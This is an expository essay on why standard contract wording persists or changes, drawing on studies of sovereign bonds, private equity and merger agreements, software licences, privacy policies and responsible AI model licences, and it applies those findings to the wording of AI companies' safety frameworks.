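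Events after 2014 favour the later view. If governments had chosen their versions deliberately, those with the local-law version would have had no reason to abandon it, since the New York courts hadn't changed its meaning. But the courts had assumed that sophisticated parties use different words to mean different things, so a phrase that a drafter may have added without much thought could decide a case worth billions of dollars.

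Government bond contracts have other defects besides the pari passu clause. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) identifies seventeen that parties had tried to exploit in recent debt negotiations. In a sample of one hundred government bond contracts from 2020 to 2022, the average contract contained nine of them. Such defects go unnoticed until a country nears default and people read its contracts closely. Russia's bonds traded at or above face value until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. When Western sanctions made default certain, readers found more than half a dozen defects in the bond contracts.

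Some of the defects look like mistakes. Most bonds let investors declare a default if the government fails to pay certain other debts, but a carelessly drafted clause covers all the government's debts, which could include the wages of local government employees. Other defects look deliberate. A bond normally lets a trustee, who is supposed to act for the investors, correct obvious errors without asking them. A bond that Zambia issued in 2012 gave this power to the government and its paying agent, and also let them make any other change that was not materially prejudicial to investors in the "sole opinion" of the government. Read literally, the clause might let Zambia cut its own interest rate and declare the cut harmless.

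Scott and colleagues asked thirty-one experienced lawyers where the defects came from and got conflicting answers. Some described careful negotiation, while others said there was no time to negotiate. The authors reconcile these answers by dividing the profession into two groups. A few experts work on both new bonds and restructurings, so they know which words will matter in a crisis, and they use that knowledge mainly for governments. Most lawyers handle only new bonds and make mistakes because they are rushed. The experts correct mistakes that hurt their clients but have no reason to remove wording that helps those clients. Consistent with this explanation, careless mistakes were less common in the sample than changes that favoured governments or unsuitable terms left over from the early 1990s.

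The results are preliminary. The authors also chose the seventeen defects because each had already come up in disputes, so the sample can show how common those defects are but not how much of a typical contract is defective.

### Who gained and who paid

Elliott and the other funds that sued Argentina gained most from the pari passu clause. Argentina paid several billion dollars to settle. Investors who had accepted the restructuring also suffered, because the court could block their payments until Argentina paid the holdouts. Meanwhile, governments issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected clause. The clause matters only if a country defaults, so losses on all of those bonds were unlikely. In December 2016 the New York judge reduced the danger by explaining that he had ruled against Argentina because of its treatment of its creditors and the court as well as the clause's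 wording.

Every contract that Scott and colleagues sampled contained other defects, some favouring the government and some favouring activist investors. Arguments about these defects delay a settlement even when no court rules on them. Investors seem not to have priced them in. In the paper's preliminary results, bond prices moved noticeably each time one of its authors described such defects in a *Financial Times* article about a country in distress.

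### What AI promises have in common with the clause

Gulati and Scott warned against drawing broad lessons from government debt, which is peculiar in many ways. The clause was unusually obscure, it belonged to contracts with two sides, investors traded the bonds in a large market, and courts were willing to enforce a surprising reading. Where those conditions differ, boilerplate can change faster. In *Black Hole Apparitions*, Bernstein (2017) gives the example of the American grain trade, whose association publishes its arbitrators' decisions and reasoning. When arbitrators find a rule unclear, they say so in the decision, and the association typically revises the rule.

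AI safety promises are also vague, but usually for a different reason. Readers know roughly what OpenAI means by "sufficiently minimized" risks, but the company has kept the power to decide when a risk meets that standard. Bernstein points out that a term whose meaning has been lost can look just like one that the parties left vague on purpose. A trade body can clarify the first kind by supplying the missing meaning, but a company that wanted discretion will have little use for a clearer text.

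Contracts to supply AI to a business or government agency resemble bonds most closely, because they have two parties and a court can interpret them. A public licence for an AI model has the same problem as old debt, because a developer that clarifies a restriction in its next licence may cast doubt on the wording that still covers earlier copies. The companies behind a joint pledge may each wait for another to act first, but a court ruling is unlikely to force them to act.

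A company's safety framework has no counterparty, and nobody trades it. Courts have had little occasion to interpret one, although California's Senate Bill 53 gives the wording more legal weight. If a regulator or judge interpreted a framework in a way the company disliked, the company could revise it within days, without waiting for its competitors. The three-year delay after the New York ruling is therefore a poor guide to how long a framework's wording will last. Zambia's "sole opinion" clause may be a better guide, because it favoured the party that drafted it, which had no reason to remove it.

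## Standard terms that did change: bond voting rules, private equity and mergers

Lawyers eventually rewrote the pari passu clause, and they have changed other standard terms too. After resisting for most of a decade, governments borrowing under New York law gave up a rule that let any single lender block a restructuring, and within a year most of their new bonds had a different rule. Private equity lawyers suddenly revised a nineteenth-century clause in 2012, while bond lawyers mostly left the same clause alone. The timing of these changes helps explain why drafters waited.

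### From unanimity to a three-quarters vote

Until 2003, nearly all government bonds under New York law required every bondholder to agree before the government could reduce or postpone payments. One holder could refuse a deal that all the others wanted, or demand extra money for consenting. Bonds under English law usually had a collective action clause instead, which lets a specified majority bind all holders to new payment terms.

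Some governments may have preferred unanimity because making their debt hard to restructure signals that they don't expect to default. The rule's popularity therefore didn't prove lock-in. In *Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts*, Choi and Gulati used an interpretive shock to test whether governments and investors wanted the unanimity rule.

In 2000, Ecuador restructured bonds that had the unanimity rule. The rule protected only the payment terms, and a smaller share of holders, usually half or two-thirds, could change most of the other terms. Suppose seven of ten holders agree to swap their bonds for new ones that pay less. As part of the swap, they vote to remove protections from the old bonds, such as the government's waiver of its immunity from lawsuits. The three who refused are still owed the full amount but will find it much harder to collect. American companies already used this technique,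 known as exit consents, but investors in government debt hadn't expected it and were angry enough to form a new trade association.

If governments and investors had wanted true unanimity, they could have closed the loophole in the next bond by extending the rule to the other terms. Choi and Gulati examined 155 bonds that 34 countries issued between January 1995 and February 2004 and found no move to do so. Collective action clauses for payment terms appeared in 1.8% of the bonds issued before the shock and 8.9% of those issued in the roughly two years after it. Mexico issued a bond with such a clause in February 2003, and 62.5% of the bonds issued over the following year had one.

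The lull after Ecuador suggests that many governments had used the unanimity rule because it was standard. But some may have kept the wording because they were content with its new meaning. Others may have worried, as they did with the pari passu clause, that a correction would look like an admission about their older bonds. Choi and Gulati also concede that preferences could have changed during the financial crises of those years.

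Choi and Gulati mention one coordinated market response to a ruling, in which drafters corrected a term in convertible bonds after an American appeals court interpreted it in *Broad v. Rockwell*. They suggest that this can happen when a shock is costly to individual clients and people widely agree that the interpretation was wrong. Agreement alone can't be enough, since most market participants also thought that the Brussels court had misread the pari passu clause.

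### Pressure, a first mover and a busy law firm

Officials had been recommending collective action clauses since the mid-1990s. In 2001 the IMF proposed a more drastic bankruptcy-like process for governments, which both borrowers and investors disliked. The US Treasury preferred to solve the problem through contracts, but shortly before Mexico's offering it hinted that it might support some version of the IMF's plan if the market didn't adopt the clauses. By then, a working group from the G-10, a set of large economies, had published model wording.

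Mexico's finance ministry had been openly sceptical of the clauses. Once it used one, investors did not demand significantly higher interest, and countries including Brazil, South Korea, South Africa and Turkey followed. Brazil first set its threshold at 85%, then lowered it to Mexico's 75% after seeing that investors did not accept lower interest in return for the higher threshold. Israel, China and the Philippines kept the unanimity rule.

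The new rule weakened the government's commitment to each individual lender, because other lenders could now vote to reduce what the government owed. Mexico's contract made up for this in the same revision by raising the threshold for changing other important terms to 75%, which made exit consents harder to use, and by barring the government from voting with bonds it owned or controlled.

Choi and Gulati also found that after February 2003, bonds were significantly more likely to make restructuring easier if Cleary Gottlieb represented the government. Cleary Gottlieb advised governments more often than any other firm, on 69 of the 155 bonds. The busiest law firm on the underwriters' side and the two busiest banks made no significant difference. A law firm with Cleary Gottlieb's share of the market can largely solve the problem of going first. In the earlier example of twenty firms that share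 a term, a law firm advising nine of them could switch enough at once to make the rest follow. But the sample included only 35 bonds from the final period, so it is weak evidence about any one law firm.

In *The Dynamics of Contract Evolution*, Choi, Gulati and Posner (2012) followed the voting rules over a longer period, using more than 700 bonds that about 75 governments issued between 1990 and mid-2011. They treated each combination of voting thresholds and related provisions as a separate form of contract. The table covers the bonds under New York law. The old standard required a unanimous vote to change payment terms and half the votes to change other terms.

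| | 1990–94 | 1995–2001 | 2002–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds in the sample | 35 | 137 | 284 |
| Share using the old standard | 80% | 86% | 17% |
| Share using Mexico's 2003 form | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| New forms introduced | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Who introduced them | – | Governments that rarely issued bonds | Mostly governments that issued many |

No new form of the voting rules appeared in the calm years before Mexico's financial crisis of 1995. During the crises that followed, new forms came from Bosnia, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Egypt, whose law firms did little of this work. Four more appeared in 2003, from Mexico, Brazil, Turkey and Uruguay. Choi and colleagues think that the leading firms defended the old standard until they expected it to be replaced, and then competed to write the next one because the firm that wrote it could sell its expertise in it. The sociologists Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman,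 whom Choi and colleagues cite, had suggested that innovation typically comes from the top or the bottom of a status hierarchy. The bond data fit that idea, with firms at the bottom acting first and those at the top later.

The paper describes the early departures as experiments and suggests that the leaders learned from them, including from how investors priced them. But Choi and Gulati had earlier reported that London offices of New York law firms apparently made these departures by copying English wording into bonds for Kazakhstan, Qatar and Egypt without realising what it did. They also cited research by Mark Gugiatti and Anthony Richards, who claimed that most investors were unaware of the clauses. If so, Mexico could have learned little from the prices of those bonds about what investors would charge for a clause they noticed.

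New York didn't adopt the English standard unchanged either. Under the usual English form, holders could change payment terms with 75% of the votes at a meeting. If too few attended the first meeting, a second could go ahead with only a quarter of the bonds represented, so 75% of that quarter, or as little as 18.75% of the issue, could decide for everyone. Mexico required 75% of the whole issue. Even after the old rule had become untenable, the market chose a cautious change to it over a different rule that had been in use for decades.

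### The same clause in two markets

Under a no-recourse clause, people with claims under a contract can pursue only the company that signed it, not its owners. The clause dates from the late 1800s, when state law protected shareholders less than it does today. Drafters of corporate bonds kept copying it even when it served no purpose. In recent decades it has become important to private equity firms, which buy companies with money from a limited number of investors. But since the 1990s, courts in Delaware and elsewhere have largely limited the old wording to claims for breach of contract, so someone who alleged another kind of wrong, such as fraud, might still be able to sue the owners.

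*Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2020) compares how the two markets responded. The researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Revising Boilerplate in Private Equity and Public Company Contracts*, describes a random sample of over 600 private equity contracts and public company bonds from January 2005 to June 2019. From 2012, more than half of the private equity contracts had revised wording, including practically all of those handled by the industry's five leading law firms. The bonds changed little. The researchers also looked at about twenty bonds from state-linked borrowers and found no changes to the clause's wording.

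They expected this difference because of agency costs, the losses people suffer when those acting for them have other priorities. A private equity deal has relatively few investors, each with a lot to lose from a bad clause. Investors in public bonds are scattered. The bankers and lawyers who arrange the sale have often moved on before a defect does any harm, as have those who issue government bonds.

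Agency costs can explain why one market changed more than the other, but not why the change came in 2012. Private equity lawyers kept the old wording for years after the first rulings. In 2011 two mergers lawyers at Weil Gotshal, Glenn West and Natalie Smeltzer, published an article explaining why the clause needed revision. At a series of industry meetings the next year, West and other senior lawyers urged their colleagues to revise it. Choi and colleagues regard such coordination events as key to widespread change. The largest firms were probably best placed to agree on a replacement.

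The study is preliminary, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of agency costs. The clause mattered more to private equity owners than to the shareholders of public companies, so bond lawyers had less reason to spend time on it. West was speaking to lawyers in his own field, and the bond market may have had no equivalent campaign. The markets also differ in size. Choi, Gulati and colleagues (2023), in *Contract Production in M&A Markets*, contrast private acquisitions with "thick" markets such as bonds, where everyone uses the standard form despite its known drawbacks. Network benefits should be larger in a thick market, and they would slow revision even if every lawyer served the client perfectly.

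### Merger agreements: constant editing, slower change

Lawyers who draft merger agreements rewrite far more of their text. Anderson and Manns (2016), in *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements*, studied 12,407 agreements that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 1994 and 2014. For each pair of agreements, they calculated how many words a drafter would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other. The closest earlier match was probably the lawyer's starting point, so they used these matches to draw family trees of the agreements.

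A typical merger agreement was about 27,000 words long, and its drafters had inserted or deleted about 22,000 words in adapting it from an earlier deal. Roughly half the text matched that deal. After ten such generations, an agreement resembled its ancestor barely more than it resembled a randomly chosen agreement. Lawyers seem to have chosen their starting points mainly for convenience. The median starting point was just over a year old, and the buyer's law firm had often represented the buyer in that deal too. Outside banking, only 28% of starting points came from the same industry as the new deal.

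Anderson and Manns believe that much of this editing is cosmetic, and that it raises clients' bills and the risk of mistakes. Their best evidence is that when a company made several acquisitions, its agreements were generally more than 70% alike from one deal to the next, even though the targets differed. Heavy rewriting therefore can't always be necessary. They accept that some edits reflect real differences between deals or the demands of the other side's lawyers. Their method counts words, so it can't distinguish a rephrased sentence from a new obligation. Nyarko's missing court clauses suggest that a gap can remain after heavy rewriting.

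Merger lawyers have also had a model text to copy. In 2011, the American Bar Association published one for acquisitions of public companies, after more than fifteen years of work by hundreds of lawyers. Only one agreement in the sample appeared to be more than 50% similar to it, though the data end three years after publication and lawyers may have adopted it later. Anderson and Manns think practitioners trust a text more when two sides have actually negotiated it.

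Pandemic wording was adopted more widely. Most merger agreements have a clause that lets the buyer withdraw if something severely damages the target company's business before the deal closes. The clause lists exceptions, such as wars or natural disasters, whose consequences the buyer has to accept. Adding pandemics to the exceptions protects the seller, though most versions still let the buyer withdraw if a pandemic hurts the target disproportionately compared with its competitors.

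The French luxury group LVMH agreed to buy the jeweller Tiffany in November 2019 under a contract whose exceptions included hurricanes and terrorism but not pandemics. When COVID-19 closed shops a few months later, LVMH tried to withdraw, arguing that the parties must have deliberately left pandemics out of such a detailed list. Tiffany sued, and the companies settled on a lower price.

Other sellers had better protection. *COVID-19 as a Force Majeure in Corporate Transactions* (Jennejohn, Nyarko and Talley, 2020) searched 1,702 of these clauses from 2003 onwards for words such as "pandemic" and "epidemic". Almost no deals had an explicit pandemic exception before the H1N1 influenza outbreak of 2009, but 23% did by 2019. Lawyers also reacted quickly to COVID-19. Morgan Stanley's agreement to buy the broker E*Trade, announced on February 20, 2020, already dealt with it explicitly.

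Jennejohn, Nyarko and Talley's *Contractual Evolution* (2022) examined 2,141 deals worth more than $100 million each, signed between 2000 and mid-2020. Adoption of pandemic exceptions accelerated without a sudden jump, and by 2020 more than a third of new deals had one. Even during a pandemic, many sellers still signed without explicit protection against one, although some had broader exceptions for "acts of God" that might have covered it.

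The paper explains such curves with a model in which each deal gives a lawyer imperfect evidence of whether a new term is worth having. Lawyers who keep this information within their firms learn slowly. In a simulation, Jennejohn and colleagues let every firm see what all the others had done, and adoption rose sharply. When the shared information came from an unrepresentative sample, it delayed adoption, though experience usually corrected the mistake. The bar association's regular surveys of deal terms share information in a similar way. On this theory, a survey of what lawyers actually sign could influence them more than a model agreement. But the simulation's results depend on its assumptions, and the paper offers the merger data as an illustration of the model rather than a test.

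Merger lawyers also had less reason to worry about older contracts than the lawyers who hesitated to change the pari passu clause. A merger usually closes within months, so a new exception casts doubt on only the few deals still pending.

### What it took to move a term

A shock seems to have been necessary for the bond market to change its terms, but a shock was never enough by itself. Private equity lawyers waited years after the first rulings to change theirs, and the market for government debt went through several crises before Mexico changed its bond terms. Publishing better wording wasn't enough either, as the bar association's model agreement shows. Mexico, Brazil and Uruguay all departed significantly even from the G-10's clauses, so those clauses served more as a sign that change was coming than as a text to copy.

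Change can be much less frightening once someone else has visibly gone first. Governments could only guess how much extra interest investors would demand for a collective action clause until February 2003, when Mexico's bond gave them an example to look at. An AI company that strengthened its safety framework could similarly show competitors how much the stricter promise reduced sales or delayed releases, and one that weakened its framework would show them how much criticism to expect.

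The importance of official pressure is harder to judge. In 2004 Choi and Gulati attributed the change mainly to market forces, noting that it depended on a country's credit rating and choice of lawyers. By 2012 Gulati and his co-authors considered outside calls for change an important reason leading law firms stopped defending the old standard. The later view is more convincing, because pressure could have worked through those same firms. The threat of an IMF bankruptcy process also gave borrowers and investors a reason to act that they lacked when officials only made recommendations.

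Whether AI companies fix the wording of their safety promises depends largely on who the old wording harms. Private equity owners could lose their own money through a defective clause, and they had lawyers who could fix it. If a vague promise in a safety framework fails to prevent a disaster, most of the harm falls on people who have no say in the drafting, while a strict promise costs the company money whenever it delays a release. The incentives that led private equity lawyers to repair their contracts could therefore lead AI companies to loosen their frameworks. Companies may not tighten vague promises unless they face something closer to the IMF's proposal, a credible prospect of rules they would like even less.

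## Terms that one side can rewrite alone: software licences and privacy policies

Bond and merger lawyers need the other side to accept new wording, but a company that sells software to the public writes the licence itself, offers every customer the same terms, and can replace them in the next release. Websites can also rewrite their privacy policies alone, as AI companies can their customer terms and safety frameworks. If contract wording persisted mainly because both sides have to agree to change it, these texts should change often.

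### Seven years of software licences

In *Set in Stone?* (2013), the legal scholars Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Taylor compared the licences that 264 software companies used in 2003 and 2010. The companies ranged from famous publishers to tiny firms, with a median revenue of $1.7 million in 2003. For each licence, the researchers recorded 32 terms, such as those on warranties, damages and transfers, and noted whether each matched the default under American sales law.

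Only 39% of the companies changed any of the 32 terms. Most of those changed one or two, though a few changed more than ten. Across the sample, about 5% of terms changed. *Learning in Consumer Standard Form Contracts*, a preliminary draft by Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler that uses the same sample, reports that licences with no changed terms grew by a median of one word. Three in five companies therefore left their licence practically untouched for seven years, although they needed nobody's permission to rewrite it.

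On these figures, texts that one side controls don't change more often than negotiated ones. Merger lawyers rewrite far more when they adapt an earlier agreement, and the voting rules in government bonds changed faster once Mexico had become the first to change them. The comparison is rough, because researchers studied those bond terms after they had caused problems, whereas most of the 32 licence terms had probably caused none.

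Being able to rewrite terms alone does seem to help when there is a reason to change them. Marotta-Wurgler and Taylor found that terms became more common as courts became more willing to enforce them, and less common as courts turned against them. Bond lawyers, by contrast, took years to respond to a court ruling that most of them thought was wrong. Younger, larger and growing companies, and those with their own lawyers, were more likely to revise their licences. The licences also became less alike over the seven years, so sellers probably saw little benefit in matching one another's wording.

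### Who gained from the changes

The average licence became more favourable to the seller. The table shows the share of licences with each of six terms.

| Term | 2003 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| The seller may collect or share the user's personal data | 5.3% | 10.2% |
| The seller may disable the software remotely if the user breaks the terms | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| The seller may change the terms | 7.6% | 10.6% |
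| The user may not reverse-engineer the software | 66.3% | 71.6% |
| The seller disclaims implied warranties | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| The seller gives a limited warranty that the software works | 29.5% | 31.1% |

Only the limited warranty helps the buyer, and its increase is small enough to be due to chance. Across all 32 terms, 3.9% moved away from the legal default, which usually favours the buyer, and about 1.4% moved back to it. The drift was slow, partly because many licences already favoured the seller in 2003.

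Few of these sellers had reserved the right to change the terms, so most could rewrite them only for future buyers. Boyack's companies, which were larger and sold online, had all reserved that right. This suggests that the licence study understates how much freedom a large company now has, though the two samples are too different to show a trend.

Customers can sometimes resist changes to a company's terms, but only changes they notice. Taylor's *Consumer-Driven Changes to Online Form Contracts* (2011) describes how Facebook rewrote its entire user agreement in 2009 after a backlash against an update to its terms.

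### Revision as learning

Sellers may also revise their terms for reasons that have little to do with exploiting anyone. Some of the new licence terms dealt with new technology, and a company that starts to collect data has to write something about it. A seller can also learn from experience that a term was a mistake.

Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler model this second possibility. In an invented example, a warranty is worth $10 to each buyer, so the seller can charge $10 more by including it. The warranty costs the seller $5 per copy if the product is reliable and $15 if it isn't, and the seller thinks there is a 40% chance that it is reliable. The expected cost is (0.4 × 5) + (0.6 × 15) = $11, so the seller expects to lose $1 per copy.

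A seller who offers the warranty anyway learns its true cost and keeps it in the next period only if that cost is $5, for an expected gain of 0.4 × 5 = $2. Over the two periods, the seller's expected gain is $1. Learning lowers the chance of reliability above which the warranty is worth offering from one half to one third. A seller who disclaims the warranty gets no claims, so it learns nothing about the warranty's cost and has no new reason to reconsider.

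The theory predicts that companies will revise a term more often if they started with a version they can learn from. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler sorted the 32 terms by whether sellers could learn from one version, both or neither. Where sellers could learn from only one version, companies that began with it changed the term 7.2% of the time, compared with 3.4% for companies that began with the other. Where sellers could learn equally from both versions, or from neither, the rate was 5.2% whichever version they began with. The gap between 7.2% and 3.4% remained when the researchers compared terms within the same contract, so a few companies that rewrote everything can't explain it. The published paper, *Learning in Standard-Form Contracts*, covers business as well as consumer contracts and uses interviews with in-house lawyers to support the finding.

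Learning probably explains some of the revision, but the test can't easily separate it from self-interest, because sellers usually learn more from offering the generous version of a term. For ten of the terms, such as those on implied warranties and damages, the law protects the buyer unless the seller opts out. Sellers who had left such a protection in place removed it 7.3% of the time, while those who had removed one restored it only 3.2% of the time. Sellers who simply wanted fewer obligations would behave in much the same way. Sellers also learn only about the costs and benefits that reach them. If a defective program ruins a customer's work and the licence excludes liability, the customer learns what the defect costs, but the seller may never hear about it.

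### Longer and vaguer privacy policies

American law has given websites wide freedom over what their privacy policies promise. In the mid-1990s, US policymakers chose a system called "notice and choice". Companies would disclose, mostly voluntarily, what they did with personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, would act against inaccurate disclosures. A California law that took effect in 2004 required commercial websites to post a privacy policy, and in practice it set the rule for the whole country.

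*Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,071,488 English-language policies from more than 130,000 websites, using copies saved by the Internet Archive. The median policy grew 74%, from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. Policies also became harder to read, and by 2019 the median one required a college reading level.

"May include" and "may collect" were among the five two-word phrases whose use grew most. The share of policies containing them rose by 24 and 22 percentage points. Amos and colleagues suggest that policies may be becoming more ambiguous, but leave the question to further research. Notice and choice gives companies a reason to use ambiguous wording. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a precise promise, but "may collect" is accurate whether or not the company collects anything.

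Many privacy policies are also incomplete. An earlier study found web beacons, tiny invisible images that can track visitors, on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular websites. In 2019, only 25.8% of policies mentioned them. The real gap may be smaller, because the second figure includes many sites that are less popular, and some policies link to the tracking company's own policy instead.

Official guidelines without legal force seem to have had a limited effect. *Understanding Privacy Policies* (Marotta-Wurgler 2016) examined 261 policies in seven markets and found that the average one complied with 39% of the guidelines the FTC had issued in 2012. The published version, *Self Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, concludes that market forces shaped the policies at least as much as external guidelines did. Adult sites were much more likely than others to explain their practices clearly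 and to limit data sharing, though none claimed any privacy certification. Cloud-computing companies were particularly likely to follow strict security standards. Visitors to adult sites presumably care a lot about discretion, and businesses that store files in the cloud care about security. A company can therefore make a strong commitment out of self-interest, without any legal duty, at least on points where it would otherwise lose customers.

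### What European law changed

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, specifies what companies must tell people about the use of their data. It also gives people rights, such as asking a company to erase their data, and sets serious penalties for violations. Amos and colleagues found that the GDPR prompted the most widespread changes to privacy policies in a decade. In the first half of 2018, policies with phrases associated with the GDPR grew by an average of 136 lines from their previous versions. Policies without those phrases grew by an average of only 15 lines, and the median one didn't grow.

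Much of the effect was extra text. Martin Degeling and colleagues, whose figures Amos and colleagues cite, found that the median policy on popular sites in EU countries grew from 2,145 words in 2016 to 3,044 in 2018. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), which covers 25 years of policies, found that they became less readable, particularly around the time new privacy rules arrived. But Thomas Linden and colleagues, also cited by Amos and colleagues, found that policies after the GDPR covered more subjects and were generally more specific, although compliance with official guidance was still inconsistent.

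The changes also reached Americans, whom the GDPR generally doesn't protect. *Filling the Void* (2024), by Marotta-Wurgler and Kevin Davis, compares the policies companies showed to European and American users. *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with the two researchers, reports that 75% of the 177 companies sampled used the same policy for both groups. This gave many American users promises such as notice of a security breach or a copy of their data on request. Companies were more likely to extend the protections that were cheap to provide.

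The researchers attribute this mainly to the cost of running different standards within one company. They found no evidence that companies feared penalties if a European came under the American policy. The strongest predictor was whether a company had a physical presence in the EU. They suggest that compliance staff may spread norms across borders, since an American office will take the GDPR more seriously when European colleagues repeatedly urge it to.

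Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* found instead that most American online services gave more protection to European consumers than to American ones, and that EU law had only a limited effect on how the services operated. This and the earlier finding could both be right if many companies publish one document for everyone but reserve some of its rights for Europeans. Counting identical policies would then exaggerate how much protection Americans gained.

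Companies also kept some freedom under the GDPR. *Contracting for Personal Data*, an earlier article by Davis and Marotta-Wurgler, found that compliance varied by market, and the researchers say in the NYU interview that it was imperfect even in Europe.

Technical measurements can show whether companies behaved differently, which privacy policies can't. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. After the GDPR took effect, the sites reduced their connections to outside technology providers, especially for requests involving personal data. Sites with audiences outside the EU did the same, although the law didn't bind them. The GDPR therefore made policies longer, changed the substance of many promises and apparently changed some conduct.

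### What this predicts for a safety policy

A company that can edit its safety policy at will probably leaves most of the wording alone most of the time. When it does make changes, firm promises are most at risk, because vague ones rarely constrain the company. For example, an AI company might promise to hold back each new model until outside testers approve its safeguards. The first time the testers delay a launch, managers have a reason to reopen that promise. If the policy had said only that the company "may consult" outside testers, the launch would have gone ahead and managers would have had no reason to revisit the wording. Over several editions, the policy will probably grow longer, keep its vague clauses and lose some of its firm ones.

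AI companies will probably also revise their terms more often than the average software seller did. The leading ones are young, fast-growing and have their own lawyers, and all three traits were associated with more revision in the licence sample. Their technology also changes quickly, which gives them legitimate reasons to edit and makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether an edit is a routine update or weakens a commitment.

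The prediction is weaker where outsiders read the text. Researchers and journalists follow safety frameworks much more closely than customers follow software licences, so a company that deletes a promise risks a backlash like the one Facebook faced. The adult sites and cloud companies also suggest that a firm promise can last if important customers want it. The prediction would be wrong if companies' edits to their frameworks since 2023 mostly tightened vague clauses, or left promises unchanged after they had become burdensome.

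A legal mandate could change the terms companies write, depending on what it requires. The GDPR specified rights and disclosures, and companies added them to their privacy policies. The US notice-and-choice approach mainly held companies to whatever they had chosen to disclose, which gave them a reason to word their policies loosely. A safety law that only required companies to publish a policy and follow it would give them a similar reason to replace "will" with "may".

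## Use restrictions in licences for AI models

Software sellers mostly write licences to protect themselves, but some AI developers also use them to protect other people. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The developer can't see what people do with these copies or take them back. Some developers try to keep some control by using a responsible AI licence, which lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass the list on.

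### How the list travels

BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote an influential licence with use restrictions for its language model BLOOM. People may copy, modify and distribute BLOOM free of charge, even commercially, but must not use it for any of thirteen purposes, such as harassing others, giving medical advice or predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who shares the model must include these restrictions in their own agreement with the recipient as "an enforceable provision". The same applies to derivatives, including new models trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly.

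BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a guide to a related licence for code-writing models, gives the example of a company that adapts a model and sells it as a coding assistant. The company can choose its own commercial terms, but they must include the licence's use restrictions.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, trace the idea of use restrictions in AI licences to a 2018 proposal. Such restrictions spread widely only after BLOOM's licence appeared in May 2022. Three months later, the research group CompVis adapted that licence for its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with its own list of forbidden uses. Its commercial conditions required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a further licence and barred everyone from using Llama 2's output to improve a rival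 language model.

### Forty thousand repositories

McDuff and colleagues counted licences on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, covered 1% of the repositories that stated a licence in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024. By then, 41,700 repositories used a RAIL and another 3,566 used the Llama 2 licence. Only Apache, a software licence that allows almost any use, was more common, though RAILs ranked fourth by downloads. Much of the growth came from people who modified a few famous models and had to keep the restrictions, so the total doesn't represent over 40,000 independent decisions.

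The researchers also interviewed four developers who had released prominent projects under these licences. The developers wanted to share their work but worried about misuse, which they found ordinary open-source licences did not address. One said that licensing was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team lacked. Another avoided modifying an existing open-source licence because users would struggle to tell the versions apart. Drafting costs, which explain little about contracts worth millions of dollars, may therefore matter more when researchers without lawyers write the terms.

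To compare the licences, McDuff and colleagues grouped 77 clauses from seven of them into 22 types. Almost all the licences dealt with discrimination, disinformation and illegal use, but they differed on medicine and the military. The researchers argued that this variety would confuse users and weaken the licences' effect. They proposed "standardized customization", in which developers use a software tool to choose from a common set of clauses. Some of the researchers had an interest in the success of this form of licence, since McDuff and his co-author Danish Contractor also helped write *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, a 2022 post by the group that co-developed BLOOM's licence.

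### What Stable Diffusion copied from BLOOM

CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) kept eleven of the thirteen use restrictions in BLOOM's licence, ten of them word for word. The table compares some of the main provisions.

| Provision | BLOOM, May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on the restrictions | Required in any agreement | Same words |
| False information | Forbidden if the purpose is to harm others | Same, with "and/or content" added |
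| Harassment and defamation | Forbidden | Same words |
| Medical advice | Forbidden | Same words |
| Predicting crime | Forbidden, with "text profiling" as an example | Same words |
| Impersonation | Forbidden | Removed |
| Content without a notice that a machine generated it | Forbidden | Removed |
| Using the latest version | Users must make reasonable efforts | Same words |

Some of the copying looks careless. A ban on "text profiling" is of little use in a licence for an image generator. A ban on impersonation would seem more relevant, since the software can make pictures of real people. Under both licences, a user who brings certain patent lawsuits loses patent rights to "the Model and/or Work", but neither licence defines "Work". The term is apparently left over from the Apache licence, which does define it. As with the pari passu clause, drafters copied words that no longer served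 their purpose.

Other changes may have been deliberate, such as CompVis dropping the notice requirement. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that the BigScience member yjernite started, one user objected that the requirement would affect research on hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Artists might also have disliked having to label every picture. But there is no direct evidence of why CompVis dropped the requirement.

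Later drafters edited the list of forbidden uses in different ways, so its structure persisted more than its wording. BigCode kept the notice requirement, dropped the duty to use the latest version, and added a ban on generating malware. Meta restricted many of the same uses in its own words. Under BLOOM's licence, users may not "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while under Llama 2's policy they may not "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate" harassment, abuse, threats or bullying.

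### A licence generator with ten fixed clauses

In March 2024, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues put a tool for creating licences online. They report in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) that people had used it to create 308 licences by May 2025. Every licence had to include ten clauses drawn from existing licences, and users could add any of fifteen others. Popular clauses covered deception, illegal use and malware. Users were least likely to choose clauses about activities that risk death or injury, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm.

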